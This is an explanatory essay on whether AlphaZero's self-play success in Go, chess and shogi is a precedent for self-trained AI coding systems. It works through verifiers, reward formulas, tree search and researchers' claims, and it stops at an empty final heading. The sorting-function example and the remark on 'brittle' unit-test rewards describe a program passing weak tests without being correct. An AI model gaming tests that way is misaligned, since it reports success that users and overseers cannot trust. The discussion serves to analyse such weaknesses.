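# Self-play in games as a precedent for progress in AI coding

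## The claim and the terms it uses

Self-play means training an AI model on games against itself, or on tasks that it or a copy of it has written. The idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers programs of the 1950s, but its present reputation rests mostly on two programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single algorithm. Both were given only the rules, started by playing random moves, and became stronger than any human player.

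Several groups now want to repeat the success of self-play in games with computer code. They argue that a computer can run and check a program as automatically as it can score a game. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) explicitly cite AlphaZero as a precedent. They argue that coding models still learn from bug reports and tests that people wrote, and mostly replay what human developers have already done, a dependence that is "unlikely to scale indefinitely". They propose using one language model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them, and present this as a first step toward systems that surpass people at understanding, changing and writing software. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison for a model that writes small programming puzzles and solves them, using Python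 to check the answers. An earlier version of the idea appears in Microsoft's *AI self-play for algorithm design*, where each puzzle is a short Python program that checks a proposed answer.

### The argument in four steps

Without the technical detail, the argument runs like this:

1. Go has an automatic judge. A computer can apply the rules to a finished game and work out who won.
2. Self-play against that judge took a program past human level without any human games.
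3. Code has an automatic judge as well, since a computer can run a program and test what it does.
4. Therefore self-play can take code past human level, and the improvement can continue.

Steps 1 and 2 describe what has already happened. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, concluded that a program can reach superhuman level "without human examples or guidance". Step 3 is a common assumption in the field. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) and the win or loss of a game as ways a machine can check success, though it grants that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The assumption also shapes what researchers work on. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed self-play studies of language models and found them concentrated in domains with this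 kind of check.

Even if all three premises hold, step 4 does not logically follow. They establish that Go had a judge and that self-play in Go went well. Extending this to code requires assuming either that the judge was the part that mattered or that code also has whatever else mattered. Much of the disagreement is about that unstated premise. The conclusion also combines two claims, "past human level" and "can continue", and evidence for one need not support the other.

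### A sorting function and five tests

The technical vocabulary is easier with an example at hand. Suppose the task is to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and somebody has supplied five tests, each an input with its correct output:

| Test | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| 2 | [ ] | [ ] |
| 3 | [5] | [5] |
| 4 | [2, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 2] |
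| 5 | [4, −1, 0] | [−1, 0, 4] |

A language model writes a program one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the computer draws one according to those probabilities. The model is called a *policy* because it is a rule for choosing the next step. The word means the same thing in games. AlphaZero's policy was the part of its network's output that gave each move in a position a probability. The notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ usually means the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) answers a task $x$ with exactly the complete program $y$.

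Suppose the model writes a function that removes duplicates before it sorts. When a computer runs it on the five inputs, tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 pass, but on test 4 the function returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2]. *Execution feedback* is the information the run produces: the failed test, the output, any error message and the running time. The *verifier* is the procedure that automatically decides whether the outcome counts as success, and here it checks whether all five tests pass. The *reward* is the number used in training, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A program that passes four of the five tests therefore gets 0, the same as one that crashes on the first line.

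Execution feedback contains much more information than the reward, and methods differ in how much of it they use. The simplest methods train only on the reward, which is 1 or 0. In *RLEF* (2024), the model also receives the error messages and test results and then tries again, but the reward depends only on whether the final version passes held-out tests.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training a language model on rewards from an automatic check. In the cycle that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model receives a task and writes several candidate solutions, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and an update to the parameters makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes eight sorting functions and three of them pass, a *solve rate* of 3/8. One common form of the update subtracts the group's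 average score from each attempt's score, so a passing function counts as 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 and a failing one as −3/8. After enough rounds, the model nearly always sorts correctly. When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of training therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, which is one reason its advocates want a model that can write new tasks.

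In symbols, the objective in *Tulu 3* is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is the verifier's reward (10 for a correct answer in that work, 0 for anything else), and the first term is the average reward over answers sampled from the model. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. AlphaZero had no such term. Its network started from random numbers, so there was no earlier model worth staying close to, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including code.

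*Tulu 3* used the method on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following, but not code. A suite of unit tests is now a standard example of a verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) lists it as one and calls rewards from such verifiers "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". Their reliability depends on the tests. A function that sorts the first three numbers and ignores the rest would pass all five of the tests above, and *Propose, Solve, Verify*, a paper on self-play with machine-checked proofs, calls rewards from unit tests "brittle".

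### Three meanings of "unbounded"

The second half of the conclusion is that improvement can continue. People often express this by calling self-play unbounded, but they can mean quite different things.

The claim may be only that human examples don't limit how good a model can become. A model that learns by imitating expert games is trained to match the experts, whereas DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaZero showed this by beating chess and shogi programs that were already stronger than the human champions, without ever seeing a human game.

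A more demanding reading is that improvement does not *plateau* before reaching the best possible result, where to plateau means to level off so that more training brings little or nothing. Go has a best possible result because it involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and rules that forbid endless repetition make the game finite. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess led to a general theorem that perfect play in such games has a fixed outcome, and that one side can force a win if draws are impossible. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says that a player with a powerful enough computer could search all possible futures and always stay among the winning ones. Nobody can do this in practice, because a naive tree of those futures has something like $361^{300}$ branches.

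A self-play program could therefore reach the ceiling in principle, but AlphaZero's victories do not show how close it came, because they only compare it with its opponents. Its losses in Go show that it had not reached the ceiling. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100 games of Go against an earlier AlphaGo Zero, of which AlphaZero lost 19 as white and 21 as black. A perfect player can always win with one of the two colours, so AlphaZero lost at least 19 games that perfect play would have won. This was after a fairly short training run, and longer training might well have narrowed the gap. Measuring the distance to the ceiling properly requires positions whose optimal moves are known. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares KataGo, a strong open-source program, with a solver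 that can compute the optimal moves in Go endgame puzzles.

The most ambitious meaning is that improvement never ends because new tasks never run out. Zhao and colleagues write that their loop of proposing and solving tasks "can be repeated indefinitely". No finite board game can be evidence for this. In Go, the only problem is how to win, and a program that had solved it completely would have nothing more to learn from playing.

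Running forever is also a weaker property than continuing to produce something worth learning. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to define the stronger property. They call a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if, however much the observer has learned so far, something less predictable is still to come. They are learnable if seeing more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. A television tuned to static runs forever but is not open-ended, because the static stops being novel once the viewer has worked out that it is uniform noise.

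Their paper also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while, such as AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Even with that many variants, AdA's novelty started to plateau after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for a human observer, since it kept finding play that beat even people who had studied its earlier versions. But an observer who already knew perfect play would learn no new winning ideas from the same sequence of programs. The precedent from games therefore supports "past human level" quite directly, but supports "can continue" at most up to perfect play in a finite game.

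### What the game setting supplied

Besides an automatic judge, the game setting gave AlphaZero exact rules, an opponent of equal strength, one fixed game, simulation that took little compute, and a search method that could improve on the network's own choice of moves.

Even Go needed more exact rules for a computer to score games without human judgement. Human players finish a game by agreeing that it is over and which stones are dead, and if they disagree they play on. Jang explains that Go programs instead use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which each side scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones can reach. On an unfinished board, these rules can award points for stones that any good player would consider dead, so programs have to play such positions out to the end before scoring them.

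AlphaZero needed no outside opponent. Its latest network chose the moves for both sides, so the opposition improved exactly as fast as the learner did. The legal moves and the definition of winning did not change during training, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of the system for each of the three games.

Simulation was cheap in the sense that a game needs only computation. A move changes a few entries in a grid, and nothing has to happen in the outside world. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, but Jang says that a strong Go program now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

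The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeatedly exploring promising continuations and averaging their estimated results. For each position, it produced move probabilities that were usually better than the network's initial output, and training moved the network toward them. This helped considerably because a game of Go can last 250 to 300 moves and the result is known only at the end, whereas search provided a training target at every move.

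## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

### Self-play before 2017

Samuel's checkers program learned by comparing its own estimates at different points in a game. If a position had scored well but the game looked bad a few moves later, the program lowered its score for similar positions. Researchers now call this temporal-difference learning. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it to train TD-Gammon, a small neural network that played backgammon against itself and reached master level. Self-play also had some success in chess, Othello and Scrabble, though usually with a lot of human help. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* mentions hand-designed descriptions of the position, hand-set piece values, and existing programs used as training opponents.

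Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo (1996) and RLGO, learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves, but neither got beyond weak amateur play. A computer could score their finished games automatically, as it later did for AlphaGo Zero, so self-play and automatic scoring were not enough by themselves. By 2017 researchers also had far larger networks and far more computing power, and DeepMind had put a tree search inside the training loop.

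DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's training began with human games. A network learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move, and it predicted 57% of the moves correctly. The network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the update made all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. This stage closely resembles the reinforcement learning that now trains language models on code, where a single result at the end also applies to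 every step that led to it.

Self-play also produced the data for a second network, which learned to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo's tree search used a network to suggest moves. It evaluated positions by combining the second network's predictions with the results of fast simulated games. The search worked better when its suggestions came from the weaker network, which only imitated people, than when they came from the self-play network. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose among several promising moves, whereas the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one. So AlphaGo still depended on human games for its candidate moves. AlphaGo Zero had to learn both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions without any human games.

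### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both jobs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position (the stones on the board, the last few positions and whose turn it is), and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The output $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, where +1 is a certain win. The parameters start random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

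Training then repeats the following steps:

1. In each position of a game, the program runs a tree search. The probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ suggest which moves to explore, and $v$ evaluates the positions they lead to.
2. The search produces its own move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program picks a move from these and then does the same for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw, which chess and shogi allow.
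4. The program stores every position of the game along with its $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves toward $z$, and the updated network goes on to play more games.

In this notation the network's own policy is $\mathbf{p}$, while $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ belongs to the search.

To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked clearly lost, so its own estimate of the outcome decided those games instead of the rules. DeepMind checked these estimates by playing 10% of the games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game the program could have won.

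### One search step in numbers

The search builds a tree of positions connected by moves. For each move $a$ from a position $s$ it keeps a visit count $N(s,a)$, the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that the search has found after that move, and the network's initial probability $P(s,a)$. A *simulation* is one walk down this tree from the current position. At every position along the way it takes the move

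$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + U(s,a)\,\big], \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

The expression $\arg\max_a$ means "the move with the largest total". $Q$ is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. $U$ is a bonus for exploring, which is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The sum $\sum_b N(s,b)$ counts the visits to all the moves from $s$, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much exploring matters compared with the values found so far.

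Suppose a position has three legal moves, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | $U$ | $Q+U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

For move B, the bonus is $0.3 \times \sqrt{16} / (1+4) = 0.24$. B has the largest total, so the next simulation follows B, even though the network originally preferred A. The simulation keeps choosing moves this way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates once. The network's $\mathbf{p}$ gives the initial probabilities for the new moves, and its $v$ is included in the average for every move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. If the game is over at that position, the rules determine the value instead.

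Suppose the new position is worth 0.6 to the player who chose B. The values from B's four earlier visits added up to 0.4, so the total for its five visits is now 1.0 and its average rises to 0.20. The three bonuses now all happen to be 0.21, because the visit counts plus one (12, 6 and 2) are in the same proportion as the network's probabilities. The moves therefore differ only in $Q$, which is highest for B, so the next simulation goes to B again.

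If the three averages stayed at 0.05, 0.20 and −0.20, the visits after 100 simulations would be about 30, 68 and 2. The search turns these counts into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favors the most visited move. At $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are the shares of the visits, here 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves of each training game, to get a variety of positions, and a temperature close to 0 after that.

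### What the network trains on

The network started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search arrived at 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. Training reduces that difference, and the error in predicting the result, by minimising the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave $v = 0.1$ and the player then won, the term is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The second term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. It multiplies the logarithm of each network probability by the matching search probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example it equals 1.02, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched those from the search. The last term adds up the squares of all the parameters, $\|\theta\|^2$, and multiplies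 the sum by a small constant $c$ (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

The loss contains no human moves or opinions about who is ahead. Human knowledge enters mainly through the rules, which the search needs for every simulated move, and through a network design that suits a grid-shaped board. AlphaGo Zero also used the equivalence of rotated and mirrored Go boards to get eight training positions from each one it played. AlphaZero dropped this technique because it doesn't work in chess or shogi.

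### Why the search gives better targets

The network produces $\mathbf{p}$ in a single pass, while the search's probabilities draw on up to 1,600 further evaluations, many of them of positions several moves deeper, which are often easier to judge. For example, a natural-looking move may lose a large group of stones five moves later. The network may miss this when evaluating the current board, but it can easily tell which side is ahead once the stones are gone. Simulations that follow the bad move return low values, so $Q$ falls and the visits shift to other moves. The network then trains on the corrected probabilities and learns to give the move a lower probability in its initial pass.

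AlphaZero's search also benefits from averaging over many positions, because errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel, as Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaZero preprint. Conventional chess programs instead use alpha-beta search, which works back from the single best line of play for both sides and can therefore carry the largest error up to the current position.

After the network learns from the search's output, the next search starts with better move suggestions and evaluations, so its output improves again. This is called *policy iteration*, which alternates between measuring how good the current policy is and improving it. The final results $z$ tie the evaluations to actual game outcomes. Without them, the search and the network could converge on the same wrong evaluations.

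The search's training targets are not guaranteed to improve on the network's own move choices. The AlphaGo Zero paper claims only that the search "usually" picks much stronger moves. In theory, this kind of search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 per move. If the network consistently misjudges some type of position, the search will repeat the mistake, and game results can correct it only if the training games reach such positions.

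The loop can start from random play because the ends of games are the easiest part to learn. Even random games have winners, so the network can begin by learning which nearly finished boards are won. The search can then steer toward those boards, and useful evaluations spread backward to earlier positions. The sample games that DeepMind published are consistent with this explanation. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play reflected influence, territory and which groups of stones could survive. By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several fights at once. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

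AlphaGo's self-play stage in 2016 rewarded every move the winner made, including blunders. In AlphaGo Zero, the search evaluated each move separately, so it could still assign a low probability to a blunder by the eventual winner.

### An opponent of the same strength

Search does little good if the games contain nothing to learn. A beginner network that played only against a champion would lose every game. It would quickly learn to predict −1, a loss, from every position, and the search would have no reason to prefer one move to another. A strong network that played only against beginners would also learn little, because it would win every game. The result of a game carries the most information when both sides are equally likely to win. A 50–50 game without draws yields one bit, whereas a game that one side wins 99% of the time yields only 0.08 bits on average.

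In self-play, the two sides are always equally strong, so nobody has to design a curriculum or find stronger opponents. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improved the program slightly, which also raised the quality of the games it learned from next.

DeepMind chose the opponent differently in each program. AlphaGo played against a pool of its earlier versions, which was meant to keep the network from specialising in beating its current self. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far played both sides, 25,000 games at a time, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game trial match. AlphaZero dropped the trial and always used the latest network. A program trained against itself could in principle keep learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. Earlier research had suggested such problems, but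 DeepMind reports that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly and showed no sign of them.

Equal strength does not guarantee variety, however, since two copies of the same player could repeat the same few games. The random choice of moves early in each game helps with this. AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position,

$$P(s,a) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a,$$

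where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $\eta_a$ is the noise, and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is its share. The search therefore sometimes examined moves that the network had dismissed. Even so, the training games covered only a tiny part of what is possible on a Go board, and researchers later found serious weaknesses in strong self-play programs.

### The training runs and the matches

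| Run | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | about 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | about 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 34 hours |

The AlphaZero figures come from the 2017 preprint. The published version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), gives the same training times for chess and shogi but 13 days for Go.

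The short training times are a little misleading, because nine hours on the 5,000 chips that generated the chess games is about five years of work for one chip. If AlphaGo Zero's games lasted 200 moves on average, its three-day run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations. Training the networks took much less hardware. AlphaGo Zero used 64 graphics processors for this, and the finished program played its matches on a single machine with four of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) chips.

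After 36 hours of training, the smaller AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the original match, although AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs and had trained for several months. The two programs also had different networks, so the score doesn't prove that human data holds a program back, though people often cite it as proof. When DeepMind trained several network designs on the same set of games, the newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions into one added around 600 more.

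Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of human data. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate human players, and the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. The imitator still predicted professionals' moves better (54% against 49% for the self-play network after three days), so AlphaGo Zero had apparently found a different way to play. The second comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same training algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but the larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Starting from human games didn't stop a program from becoming superhuman, but it gave no lasting advantage.

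In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer championship. The preprint reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses at one minute per move. For the 2018 paper, DeepMind ran a longer match under conditions closer to a tournament, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Counting draws as half a point, its score fell from 64% in the first match to 57% in the second. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. Its margin in chess was still much smaller than in Go, partly because strong chess players often draw.

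In shogi, AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. It used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, which is the best evidence that the method was not specific to Go. But what it learned in one game did not transfer to the others. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

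### How much of the strength came from search

DeepMind measured this by entering AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without its search. The bare network played whichever move it gave the highest probability, while the other programs had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (the version that beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
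| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the usual formula would give the bare network about one win in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody has tested such odds, and ratings this far apart depend on results against players in between, but the gap is clearly very large. Without search, the network would have rated below a program from 2015, even though it had learned from the strongest Go player in the world.

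During training, the advantage of the search's targets over the network's own suggestions was probably smaller than the 2,130 points measured in the tournament. A search took about 0.4 seconds in the training games, while in the tournament AlphaGo Zero could search for about twelve times as long.

In another way, the figure understates the role of search, because the bare network had learned from millions of games played with search. It came within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which ran a full tree search on 176 graphics processors. The network's immediate assessment of a position now included much of what had once required looking ahead.

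Measuring how much search contributed to learning would require training the same network by self-play without search. The closest experiment in these papers is AlphaGo's self-play stage from 2016, which used only the results of games. The resulting network won over 80% of its games against the imitation network, which corresponds to a gain of at least 240 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the self-play network had an older design and had first been trained on human games. The result shows that self-play can improve a policy without search, but it is not evidence that self-play alone would have taken a program from random moves to superhuman play.

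A good network can reduce the amount of search a program needs to play chess well. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and that it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

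## The case that code will follow Go

People who expect AI to repeat its success at Go want to copy different parts of AlphaZero. Some think the most important part was an opponent that always matched the learner's skill. Others point to the automatic judging of results, or to learning without human examples. Many are not talking about code in particular, and the best evidence from code is about automatic judging.

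### An opponent that keeps up

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made one of the boldest claims for self-play when he called it "a key path to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can. The phrase comes from a heading in a progress report he emailed to Elon Musk, then a backer of OpenAI, and others on 12 June 2017, four months before DeepMind published its paper on AlphaGo Zero. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and in OpenAI (2024).

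Sutskever argues that agents competing with each other always face a challenge at the right level, because their rivals are about as clever as they are, however clever that is. An agent can meet the challenge only by outsmarting the others, so the "solution" to self-play is to become more intelligent "without bound". He compares the agents to children who find each other's company challenging, and expects the same of a group of superintelligences. He adds that a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, so its designer gets "something out of nothing".

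AlphaGo Zero soon confirmed much of this in Go, where nobody had to supply harder training material as the program improved. But improvement in Go has to end at perfect play. Improvement "without bound" therefore requires a game in which there is always a better strategy to find, and Sutskever's email gives no reason to think such a game exists.

The email's examples are simulated wrestling and agents that develop a language, and it doesn't propose self-play for programming. A month later, Sutskever told Musk that AIs should be consistently winning programming competitions within three years. He also expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". AI systems didn't outscore the best human team at a leading programming competition until 2025, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, they did not get there by competing with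 each other.

### Learning from experience in general

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a model can become competent at many things by imitating people, but that human data by definition doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They also think that models have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science.

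They conclude that a learner needs data that improves as the learner does. Training examples generated by a fixed procedure would soon be too easy, whereas an agent that acts and observes the results gets different data as its behaviour changes. The rewards should come from those results too. If people score an answer before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that those people underrate.

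Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proving theorems is closer to programming than Go is, since AlphaProof had many different problems to solve and no opponent. But it had a checker that accepts only valid proofs, and it began with human work.

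They also write that AlphaZero showed "potentially unlimited scalability" with the size of its network, the amount of experience and its thinking time. But they concede that such agents never moved from closed problems with exactly defined rewards to open-ended ones. They hope to make that possible by basing rewards on measurements from the world, such as heart rate, exam results or profit. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements that suit a user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct it when it chose badly. These rewards would be much less exactly defined than a win in Go. They present the idea as a sketch of one possible approach and have no experiment showing that it works.

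Silver and Sutton mention coding only in passing, as an area where agents have begun to learn from execution feedback. Their essay therefore supports learning from experience as a general direction, but they say little about whether software tests are good enough to learn from.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Writing for Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will have no pre-training and will not imitate anyone. That would rule out starting from a language model, as coding systems usually do. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*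 that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. Investors are confident in Silver and his colleagues, but the funding doesn't show that the method works outside games.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, co-founders of the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. This counts against having models write their own coding exercises. A model that invents puzzles and solves them inside a Python interpreter does learn from its own actions, but only in a very limited environment.

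### Why start with code

The people who do speak of code usually say they would start there because a computer can check the work. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has made the most ambitious claim of this kind. Its *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) states that "solving autonomous coding will enable superintelligence more broadly". The company planned to build a superintelligent coding system first and then extend the same approach to all other work done on a computer. It defined superintelligence as an autonomous system that does most of that work and finds better ways of doing it, as AlphaGo had found new strategies in Go.

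One of the founders, Ioannis Antonoglou, had worked on AlphaGo. The other, Misha Laskin, explained their thinking in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, an interview given when the best coding agents solved less than a fifth of the problems on a standard benchmark. Laskin says that language models are broad because the internet is in effect a huge collection of different tasks, but that they are unreliable over many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. AlphaGo was extremely reliable over long games but could only play Go. Laskin calls it the "only existence proof" that an agent can become that competent, and wants to combine its learning and search with the breadth of a language model.

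In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *RL for Autonomous Coding* (2025), Aakanksha Chowdhery, a researcher at Reflection, described how automatic checks could help. A model that solves a task on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 3,000, and good tests can pick out the attempt that worked. No user wants to wait for 3,000 attempts, so Reflection uses reinforcement learning to reduce the number the model needs. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned from moves that its search had found. Without a reliable check, the model can only take a vote among its answers, which helps much less.

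Chowdhery also argued that running the code gives a reward that is harder to exploit than one from another neural network. When an audience member asked how this differed from game-playing systems, she answered that a game program can predict what may happen next, whereas an agent in the real world never has complete information about its surroundings. She therefore expects coding agents to learn from incomplete experience.

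Reflection's founding statement claims that reinforcement learning can produce a superhuman programmer and that the abilities involved will "seamlessly transfer" to other computer work. These claims need separate evidence. Go cannot support the second, because AlphaZero had to train a new network for every game. Language models may well do better, since they start with knowledge of many subjects, but the statement includes no measurements of how much transfers.

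### Tasks without human authors

Reflection's plan does not depend on self-play. Zhao and colleagues, in *Absolute Zero*, and Wei and colleagues, in Self-play SWE-RL, do want a model to write its own tasks, because they expect human tasks to become the bottleneck. *Absolute Zero* suggests that a future system more capable than people might learn little from problems that people set. Self-play SWE-RL argues that even a fixed collection of artificial bugs cannot keep supplying the most informative examples as the model improves.

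But *Self-play SWE-RL* argues that a model can't learn everything by itself. Its thought experiment imagines a person with only a Python interpreter, the setting of *Absolute Zero*. The person could master every detail of the language, but would never discover the knowledge in real software projects that can't be inferred from Python's rules. The paper's method therefore works with existing projects.

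This view is more moderate than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests. The model no longer needs people to write each bug report and test, but it still depends on the enormous amount of human work in those projects. In Go, the rules alone were enough to generate every position worth studying.

The strongest case for code combines these arguments. A language model already knows enough to solve some programming tasks. An automatic judge can reinforce the solutions that work, including ones that no human would have written. When people can no longer supply hard enough tasks, the model can write its own and make them harder as it improves. If each part holds, code could follow Go past human level without an opponent or a blank starting point. The best public evidence is for reinforcement by an automatic judge, and it comes from programming contests.

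### What the contests showed

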